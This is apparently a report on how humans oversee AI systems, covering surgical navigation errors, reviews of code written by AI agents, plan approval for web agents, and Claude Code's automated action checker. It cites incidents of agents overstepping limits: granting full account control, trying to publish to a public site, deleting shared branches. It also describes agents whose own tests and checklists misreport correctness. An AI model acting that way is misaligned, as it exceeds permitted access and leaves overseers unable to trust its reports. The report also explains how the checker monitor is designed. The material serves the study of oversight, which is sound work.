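TruDi is a navigation system for ear, nose and throat surgery. It had been on sale for about three years when its maker, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. According to the Reuters article *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change. Since then, it had received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events. These later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between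 late 2021 and November 2025, including a leak of fluid from around the brain through the nose, a puncture at the base of the skull, and strokes in two patients after damage to a major artery.

According to Acclarent, the added software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy, and its TruPath feature calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Identifying the anatomy is an assessment, and the path is a plan that may well depend on it. If the software mislabelled an artery, it might accept a path through that artery as valid.

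Most of the injury reports, however, allege that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments, which is an error in position rather than in the computed path. TruDi already reported positions before it had machine learning, so the new software may not be the cause of such errors.

The two stroke patients are suing. Erin Ralph had an operation in June 2022 to widen a sinus opening with a small balloon, and she alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation in May 2023. She alleges that the AI made the system inaccurate, and that the company had set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology before adding it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, lists TruPath among the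 systems allegedly involved in the May 2023 case. But as Reuters describes the lawsuits, neither patient says that her surgeon followed a bad path.

Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI caused any injury. Reuters could not verify the allegations, and a court order keeps some of the evidence secret. The same surgeon performed both operations, so the two cases are not enough to separate the effect of the system from that of the surgeon's technique or choice of patients.

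Reports rose from eight in about three years, or fewer than three a year, to 100 in roughly four years, or about 25 a year. But no one has published the number of operations with TruDi in each period. If that number also rose ninefold, the rate of reports per operation stayed the same. Publicity and lawsuits can prompt hospitals to report events they otherwise wouldn't have, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event. Filing a report also doesn't require evidence of a fault. As Integra points out, a report may mean only that a surgeon was using TruDi when something went wrong.

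A better test would compare injuries per operation between the old and new software, for similar patients and surgeons. Investigators would also need the recorded instrument positions to see whether the screen was wrong and whether the surgeon was following a computed path.

The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records one position error, in which a version of the software displayed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. Acclarent warned that this could lead to leaks of brain fluid, damage to the skull base or impaired vision, and told hospitals to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed a new version. The FDA gives the cause as a "Software Design Change" and doesn't mention AI. The recall shows that a software change can make the displayed position wrong, but it doesn't link the curette to either stroke.

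### Reviewing while operating

A physicist can check a radiation plan against the prescription at a desk, and others can check it again later, but surgeons review a path partly by following it. They may feel the drill meet unexpected bone or recognise a structure through the endoscope, and these cues don't depend on the registration. In the drilling experiments, participants could also see the operating site directly. A surgeon working deep inside a sinus sees less of the surroundings, so has less to compare with the screen.

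Trust may further reduce how often surgeons look for such cues. *Automation in Surgery*, a survey of 213 German surgeons from 94 hospitals, found that they considered navigation quite reliable, relied on it accordingly, and believed it improved their situation awareness. High trust may be justified if errors are rare, but then surgeons get little practice at recognising them.

Approving the path beforehand does nothing about a registration that fails halfway through the operation. Suppose the surgeon checks the registration every *T* minutes, it shifts at a random moment between two checks, and each later check has a chance *q* of revealing the shift. On average the surgeon works with a wrong position for

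*T*(1/*q* − 1/2) minutes,

as long as the operation lasts long enough. With a check every 20 minutes and a 70% chance of noticing, that is about 19 minutes. Even perfect checks would leave 10 minutes, and the carotid artery can tear in a second. The formula also assumes that each check is a fresh chance. If the surgeon keeps testing the same landmark and the error there is small, further checks will keep passing.

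More frequent checks shorten the time a surgeon could follow a wrong path unnoticed, but they interrupt the work, as the false stops did. The best time for an extra check is just before a step the surgeon can't undo, such as drilling a hole for a screw. A new X-ray at that point gives the surgeon fresh evidence, but if the same program matches it to the scan, the program may repeat the original mistake.

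## What do reviewers miss in code written by AI agents?

Code should be one of the easiest kinds of plan to review because a programmer can run it as often as necessary before anyone depends on it, whereas a surgeon can't try out a path before following it.

Programmers keep a project's code in a shared folder called a *repository*. A *code change*, or *patch*, lists lines to add, remove or replace. Someone who wants to change the code usually opens a *pull request*, a page that shows the change with a description and lets others comment. *Tests* are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The *maintainers*, who are responsible for the project, ask for revisions, close the request, or approve the change and *merge* it, which makes it part of the main version.

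A code change is a plan because it determines what a system will do after the merge. If a change breaks refund handling in a billing program, the program will get every refund wrong until someone notices. *Coding agents* are AI systems that can read a repository, write a change, run tests and open a pull request with little human help.

### Mistakes that pass the checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people supervise a coding agent. Most rated their Python programming skill as intermediate. Each person did two rounds of three short tasks, and in each task the agent wrote one function, a self-contained piece of a program. In every round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect and one had a visible failure.

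Automatic checks passed the functions with silent defects and rejected those that failed visibly, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They couldn't move on until the code passed the checks, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and the rate varied greatly between tasks.

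| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Find each machine's current status | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
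| Merge tags that differ only in capitals | Separated them again when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |

The researchers say that participants readily identified the visible failures, but don't report a rate. A rate would mean little anyway, because a comment flagged each failure and participants couldn't continue until the checks passed.

Most people who missed a silent defect had tried to check the code. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but often their extra checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without such a check.

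Of the 43 failures, 29 happened because the participant never examined a risk specific to the task. In another five the participant examined the wrong risk, in five they misread the evidence they had, and in four they found the defect but failed to fix it. In the billing task, a charge and an equal refund should add up to zero, so testing that one example would have exposed the mistake. Testing a cancelled charge would also have been sensible, but the faulty code passed that test. Similarly, the pilots who drew an alternative to the route between two storm cells put effort into checks that couldn't reveal the danger.

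Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 for the defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into making the repair. On the tasks where they fixed the defect, they also spent more of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

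Programming experience helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57% (p = 0.041), but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Often delegating work to an agent apparently doesn't teach people how to check that work, perhaps because they rarely find out what they missed.

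In this experiment, the researchers showed reviewers their results after the first round. The share of silent defects the reviewers fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may explain some of this. Their average confidence hardly changed.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between (p = 0.046). Only six people had their tasks in the second order, so this is a weak result.

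The tasks were short and nothing depended on the outcome, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But a third of the functions had a silent defect, which may have kept people more alert than they would be at work. No group reviewed code written by a human programmer, so the 39% doesn't show whether AI-written code is harder to review.

### Does it matter that an AI wrote it?

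Some experiments have shown people the same code with either a human or an AI label. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), 385 participants reviewed code and accepted or rejected a proposed revision with one of these labels. The label had no detectable effect on how often they accepted wrong revisions, but they did so more often when the code was complex.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four files. People had written all the code before AI coding tools became common, but some parts had a label naming a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the labelled parts longer, up to 60% longer in more complex code. But their eyes made jumps of about the same length, which the researchers take as a sign that they read the labelled parts no more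 thoroughly. The researchers put faults in the files but didn't count how many faults the participants found.

Two smaller experiments suggest that an AI label makes people more careful. In one, summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 28 students checked code more and repaired it better when they knew an AI had written it. In the other, 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the supposed author was a machine. None of the four experiments suggests that people trust code more because an AI wrote it.

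Changing the label on code doesn't test how reviewers handle real differences in the code itself. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) found that AI-written code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but had more high-risk security vulnerabilities. A reviewer might find simple code easier to follow and still miss a vulnerability. None of these experiments gave people real code from both sources and counted how many errors of each type they found, which a fair comparison would require.

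People also have trouble judging AI-written claims about code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An *assertion* is a line of code that checks a condition, for example on a function's result, and raises an error if the condition is false. Participants saw functions that they could assume were correct, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly.

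Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the wrong ones as wrong, and they were equally confident about both kinds. One of the wrong assertions was for a function that looks for two numbers in a list that are closer together than some limit. The assertion skips pairs of equal numbers, although these are as close as two numbers can be. Such a mistake is easy to overlook because the assertion otherwise matches the function's description, and people who thought aloud in a follow-up often compared the two phrase by phrase.

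Plain-English explanations didn't help overall. Inaccurate explanations made people less accurate than accurate ones did, and more confident than they were with no explanation.

An assertion is an assessment because it is a claim about what is true of a function. Comparing the 49% with the 39% of silent defects that people fixed in the agent's code would be misleading. The second figure rises to 45% if it includes defects that participants found but failed to fix. Also, the programmers who judged assertions had to answer "correct" or "incorrect" every time, so they could have got half right by guessing.

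### What happens to agents' pull requests

GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, records who opens, reviews and merges each pull request. Much of the research on agents uses AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests from 2025. According to *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), the dataset's main part contains 33,596 pull requests in 2,807 repositories that each have at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks).

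*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that maintainers merged 71.5% of the agents' pull requests it studied. The rate ranged from 43% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex, and was particularly high for documentation changes, at 84%. But merge rates depend heavily on the sample. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which covers only closed requests in repositories with at least 500 stars, reports a rate of 61%. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Claude, not Codex, has the highest rate. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which maintainers accepted agents' requests less often than people's in the same popular repositories.

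*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agents' 33,596 pull requests. Maintainers merged 71.5% of the requests, so they must have merged at least about 10,900 without a recorded review, nearly half of all merged requests. Someone may still have read these changes. A developer who called on an agent may have read its code before opening the request, and AIDev doesn't distinguish these cases from agents acting on their own.

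Duma and colleagues also compared agents with people in repositories that had requests from both. Agents' requests got a review slightly more often than people's (71% against 65%), but most reviews came from other AI systems. By their counts, at least one person helped review about 30% of agents' requests and 31% of people's. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on people's requests. A reviewer can tell an agent to fix a failed check without reading the code.

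Reviewers also seem to approve more and comment less as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent requests, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the share that approved the change rose from 28% to 42%, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. These approval shares are lower than merge rates because many reviews contain comments but no verdict. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second half.

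The changes didn't get smaller over this period, and approval of people's requests in the same repositories fell. Yu and colleagues think reviewers most likely got used to approving agents' work and looked at it less closely. They acknowledge that the agents may have improved instead, since all of them were updated in 2025. The drop in comments is weaker evidence against improvement than the researchers suggest, because better code would also get more approvals and give reviewers less to comment on. A longer wait may mean only that requests were piling up.

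Researchers could settle what reviewers miss by counting the defects found later in the changes they approved, but there is little evidence on what happens after a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 22.7% of the agent-introduced problems detected by automatic code analysis were still in the latest version of the code. Such analysis flags minor faults as well as serious ones, and the figure doesn't show whether reviewers overlooked the problems or knowingly accepted them. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that when maintainers decided on agents' requests without any discussion, whether a change added or removed security vulnerabilities had no influence on whether they accepted it. But 98.5% of the changes left the number of vulnerabilities the same, so the study had few cases that could show how maintainers respond when the number changes.

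A merge rate doesn't measure how many mistakes reviewers miss, because a change with a hidden defect counts as a success if someone merges it. Rejections don't measure how many mistakes reviewers find, either. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites one study in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failed builds or tests, and another in which maintainers closed most rejected requests without commenting on any line. Developers may also skew merge rates by discarding an agent's worst changes before anyone opens a request, or by giving one agent easier tasks than another.

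### Maintainers judge patches that passed the tests

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by giving maintainers patches without naming the author. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes such an experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks. As *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains, each SWE-bench task comes from a real problem report and the pull request that solved it. The tests must fail on the old code and pass with the human solution. An agent gets the report and has to write a patch that passes the tests.

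Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR measured the AI patches against that figure instead of 100%. After this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the tests were still not good enough to merge.

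Some of these patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the code or failed to solve the original problem. The tests had missed all of these faults. Earlier studies found fewer bad patches among those that passed, probably because they looked only for incorrect behaviour, not poor style. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one in which 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. In another, 12.75% of 251 patches by an older agent were wrong but passed.

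METR warns against reading its result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt each, while human programmers usually revise their patches after feedback. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The maintainers also had no automatic checks to run, although they knew the patches had passed tests.

The experiment shows that careful reviewers see problems that tests miss, but it doesn't measure how many problems the reviewers overlook. Nobody planted errors in the patches, so a defective patch counted as a success if both the tests and the maintainer missed the defect. Reviewing code also takes a lot of judgement. Maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, although another maintainer of the same project had found every one of them good enough. Two physicists may likewise disagree about a sound radiation plan.

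### Do tests help reviewers or distract them?

Tests are well worth using because they take seconds to run, aren't subject to fatigue, and can be repeated after every edit. They also expose some hidden mistakes, and people handle visible mistakes much better. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) inserted small bugs into code that 917 programming students had asked an AI to write. The students could see from failing tests that something was wrong. They often edited the code directly, and their next attempt succeeded more often than when the code had failed because of an unclear request. No comparable check could have shown the physicists that a tumour outline had a gap.

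One drawback of tests is that they also influence where reviewers look. Khojah and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a patch was machine-made. One participant who supervised the coding agent said that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct". That assumption would be reasonable if the tests covered everything important, but the participant had been told that they didn't.

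Both arguments can be right. Suppose 20% of an agent's changes contain a defect, and a reviewer without tests catches 60% of defects of every kind. Then 8% of changes get through with a defect. If tests expose four fifths of the defects and someone fixes all of those, 4% of changes still contain a defect when they reach the reviewer. If the reviewer still catches 60%, 1.6% of changes get through with a defect. If passing tests make the reviewer less thorough, and they catch only 39%, 2.4% do.

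In this example, tests cut the total from 8% to 2.4%, but let through about 50% more of the defects they can't detect. Tests would do more harm than good only if one of those defects did roughly eight times as much harm as one they can detect. Security vulnerabilities could well meet that condition, since code can do everything its users want and still let in an intruder. All the figures except the 39% are invented.

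Passing tests are much weaker evidence that code is correct when the agent wrote the tests itself. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built programs in stages, and researchers checked each stage with tests the agents couldn't see. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages, so a reviewer would have learned almost nothing about whether the code was right from seeing the agent's tests pass. An agent that misunderstands the request may write code that does the wrong thing and a test that expects it. *Vibe Coding* (2026) also reports that AI-written tests are worse at finding faults than human-written ones.

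Running without an error message is even weaker evidence that a program is correct. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), agents wrote programs to calculate European statistics. Even under the best conditions, 18 of the 87 programs that ran (21%) gave a wrong answer.

Tests can also be too strict. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the tests in a pull request are often written to confirm one specific change, so they may fail a different solution that works equally well.

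Many programmers say they already look beyond the tests when an AI wrote the code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries what would be enough to approve a change. For AI-written code, 55.2% chose working through the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-written code. They relied less on test coverage. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI's change, compared with 19.4% for a person's.

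Working through critical cases is the kind of check that exposed the refund mistake, but a survey can't show how often people do it under pressure. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), 11 of 16 participants who had let an AI write their program spent the final stage examining it by hand. But they had only one program to examine, while maintainers may have dozens of requests waiting. At the speeds in the experiment with silent defects, people who fixed the defects would finish five or six short functions in an hour, and people who missed them would finish about ten.

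*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides some evidence that reviewers are reading code less closely. It tracked human comments on pull requests in open repositories for AI research and development. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand changed lines as in early 2024 if the request showed signs of AI use, and 46% as many if it didn't. Some programmers use AI without leaving a trace, so the second group probably includes AI-written code too. The rate would also fall if the code got longer while the number of comments stayed the same. But if reviewers are reading less closely, the similar drop in both groups suggests that the amount of code matters more than who wrote it. Having an AI review the changes first may not free reviewers to focus on serious problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites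 an experiment in which AI reviews led experts to find more minor issues but no more serious ones, and saved them no time.

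## Does approving an agent's plan before it acts prevent mistakes?

A maintainer who finds a bad code change can leave it out of the product. But general-purpose agents also book flights, move money and delete files, and a user who sees only the result may notice a mistake too late to stop it. Many agents therefore first turn the request into a plan, a list of steps that the user edits or approves before the agent carries them out. Some agents ask again before risky actions.

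*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that follows this design and operates a web browser. Users can edit the plan before the agent starts and take over the browser at any time. The agent needs their approval for any action that can't be undone, such as a payment. At the end it gives them an answer with a summary of what it did.

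Approving the plan can prevent only mistakes that are visible in it. An agent can fail in at least three ways, and two of them happen after approval.

| What goes wrong | Example | Can the user see it in the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| The plan misreads the goal | Asked to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code), an agent sets out to delete those on a shared server, when the user may have meant only their own | Yes, if the plan names the branches |
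| The agent carries out a sound plan badly | Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, an agent picks a role with full control of the account | No |
| Events overtake the plan | An upload to an internal drive fails, so the agent tries to publish the report on a public website | No |

The examples come from incidents inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. The company describes them in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

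### Do users repair flawed plans?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan approval with 248 people recruited online. Each person used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could edit the agent's plans, and the rest had to use them as they were. Within each group, about half could check and correct every action, while for the others the agent acted on its own. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models.

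Three of the six plans were flawed. The table combines people who could check each action with those who couldn't.

| Task | The agent's plan | Correct results if users couldn't edit the plan | Correct results if they could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Flawed | 0% | 12% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 75% | 70% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 43% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 92% | 79% |
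| Book a return flight | Sound | 94% | 91% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 15% | 12% |

Only the differences for the currency exchange and the alarm were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it never made the second. A tutorial had explained how to split steps, but just 14 of the 121 people who could edit the plan got the right result.

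In the alarm task, people made a good plan worse. He et al. don't say which edits were responsible, but across all tasks people used the delete button 394 times and the buttons for adding and splitting steps 309 times. Some people may have deleted details that looked unnecessary but that the agent needed. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed.

Editing raised the share of correct results by an average of about 2.5 percentage points for the three flawed plans and lowered it by about 6.6 points for the three sound ones. If these averages held elsewhere, letting people edit would improve results only if more than about 70% of plans were flawed. The averages are too uncertain to take that threshold literally, but better models should produce fewer flawed plans, so editing would have fewer mistakes to fix and more sound plans to damage. The harm from editing may be slightly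 larger than these figures suggest, because the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

More worryingly, seeing a plan apparently didn't help participants judge whether it was sound if they couldn't edit it. Before each plan was carried out, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Among those who couldn't edit, the published shares work out at 87% trust for both flawed and sound plans.

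"Flawed" and "sound" describe the plan's text here, so a flawed plan could still work. The agent usually paid the credit card bill correctly even though its plan lacked a step for looking up the card, so trusting that plan was reasonable, although He and colleagues count it as misplaced trust. But people's trust didn't match the results either. The currency plan failed every time unless someone edited it, yet 84% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

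He and colleagues think people trusted the flawed plans because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. One participant found planning difficult and "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People who could edit also reported more mental effort and less confidence in the plan, so editing had drawbacks even when it changed nothing.

### Asking what the plan assumes

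Letting people edit a plan doesn't show them what to look for. Ghosh and colleagues, whose work on cognitive forcing functions was mentioned at the start, tested whether asking a specific question would help. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-written plan and a draft that followed it. Three of the plans had planted errors that carried over into the drafts. One had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps.

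Participants first rated whether the plan and draft were ready to use. One group then chose a step and said what the AI had assumed in it, by picking from a list or writing their own answer. A second group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted error.

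People who answered the question about assumptions accepted flawed outputs least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from the control group. The experiment therefore shows that the assumptions question worked better than the what-if question, but it is weaker evidence that either is better than no question. Overall mental load was about the same in all four groups.

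An appendix makes the results harder to interpret. In its analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group has the lowest accuracy, at 33% compared with 52% for the control group. The appendix also reports higher accuracy on the tasks with errors, whereas the main text reports lower accuracy on them. The researchers may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers in this analysis. If so, the adjusted results would favour the assumptions question, and one of the two reported tests would show a significant advantage over the control group.

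Ghosh and colleagues conclude that users found the what-if question more helpful even though it worked less well. The users' ratings don't strongly support this, because the difference between the two questions was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six preferred the question about assumptions and four preferred the what-if question. In the main experiment, people rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either one alone, but answering both didn't significantly reduce overreliance.

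The interviews suggest why asking about assumptions might work. One person had no idea how to start checking a draft until the question prompted them to reread a particular step, where they noticed that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. The what-if question starts from a step the user already considers important, so they may take for granted that it belongs in the plan. Neither question points directly to a missing step.

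These participants had the finished draft, and five of the 12 interviewees read it before the plan. Someone who approves a plan before the agent acts has no draft to compare it with. The questions might help that person more, since there is nothing else to look at, or less, since there is no draft that could make a bad assumption obvious.

### Sensible steps, wrong result

Even a perfect reviewer of plans could not have prevented many of the mistakes in the experiment by He and colleagues. The agent started with a sound plan in 717 tasks but still got the wrong result in 235 of them (33%), usually because it filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action. Many of these failures came from a task involving a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request.

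When people could check each action and correct the itinerary, they got the trip right in 23% of cases, compared with 5% when the agent acted on its own. This improvement was significant and much larger than any improvement from editing the plan on this task, but most of these people still ended up with the wrong trip.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues investigated why people miss such mistakes. They ran three studies of Magentic-UI with 12 people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. In one study, they returned to finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

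Sensible steps are weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because the agent can visit the right website, open the right page and copy the wrong number. The pilots who judged a computed route only as a whole had a similar problem, since the danger was in the route's details. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when they saw the agent's work as a flowchart and 65% when they saw a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy. But each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the gap.

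The researchers then built a new display around the checklist. It marked each requirement as met, contradicted or unknown, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, using the new display for four and one like the original for the other four.

The results use *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual values, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

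| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages also show that people caught 13 of 24 errors with each display. The slight rise in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the original display. So the new display may have helped people catch errors faster, but they didn't catch more of them, and they felt surer of the 11 wrong answers they accepted.

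The checklist may have caused some of this confidence. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the researchers deliberately gave that requirement a green tick, because a real system would often make the same mistake. The tick only repeated the agent's claim, but a user could easily take it for an independent check.

Studies with 12 people are good at discovering problems. If a problem affects one user in five, the chance that it appears at least once among 12 people is

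1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 93%.

Small studies are poor at measuring how common a problem is. If three of 12 people make a mistake, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of people who would make it runs from about 5% to 57%. These studies show that some people accept wrong answers because the process looks reasonable, but not how often this happens.

The comparison of the two displays is similarly uncertain. The 
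confidence interval for the difference in time includes zero, and the interval for the difference in confidence barely excludes it. The second interval is also probably too narrow, because it treats the 22 missed errors as separate observations even though some came from the same person. False confidence is not yet an established effect, but the risk is a good reason to run a larger experiment.

### When the plan no longer fits

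In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people use Magentic-UI from the beginning, with the option to edit plans and step in. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

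A plan to look up and compare the prices would have been sound, but nobody approving it could have known that one price would be hard to find, or what the agent would do about it. The aquarium also charged different prices on different days and had a discount for residents of Washington State. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived elsewhere, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

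An agent could stop and ask whenever it has to make such a choice. Participants liked these questions and wanted more of them, but preferred to get them all at once, which is hard when the choices appear one at a time. Many participants also planned to leave the agent running while they did something else, so an agent that needs constant answers would be much less appealing.

The user's goal can change too. Some participants added items to a food order after seeing the menu, and one asked for a comparison of several sellers when the restaurant's website had technical problems. The original plan still matched the original request but no longer matched what the user wanted. When the agent revised a plan, participants asked it to show clearly what had changed so they wouldn't have to reread the whole plan.

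When a plan can't change after approval, people may be unable to fix a mistake in it even if they check every action. In He and colleagues' experiment, 64 people could check each action in the currency task but not edit the plan, which was missing a transaction. They could correct the first transaction or run it again, but they could not add a step for the missing one, and none of them got the right result.

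### Asking permission for each action

If approving the plan isn't enough, the agent can ask again before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code requested approval by default for every file it wrote and every command it ran.

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests turned off.

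Users treated plans quite differently from permission requests, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presented for approval. People may give a plan more thought because it usually comes up once, at the start of a task, while permission requests can interrupt the work a hundred times. But users can also reject a plan just to ask for a different version, and the figure doesn't show whether rejected plans were worse than approved ones. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment trusted flawed and sound plans equally often.

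A high approval rate isn't a problem in itself, because most commands are harmless. To find out whether people would stop a harmful one, Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. They did coding work in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

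Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic attributes such lapses to habit, which is plausible. But testers who approve everything quickly may also reach their fiftieth request sooner, so the later figure may include a larger share of careless testers. The commands also couldn't damage anything the testers cared about, and developers working on their own projects might be more careful. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that real users could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

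Anthropic concluded that it should stop relying on users to approve each action. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have used an automated check by default, unless the user had already chosen another setting. A separate AI model allows or blocks riskier actions, while harmless ones, such as reading files, go ahead without the check. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

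The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to approve something. This makes the checker more independent than a person who reads the agent's reasons along with the request and might accept a bad action because the reasons sound sensible.

In the test with dangerous commands, the automated check blocked 937 of 1,053 (89%). The testers stopped only six of the 116 it let through, so adding a typical tester's approval to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed. Two checks are most useful together when they miss different things, and here the testers mostly missed the same commands as the automated check.

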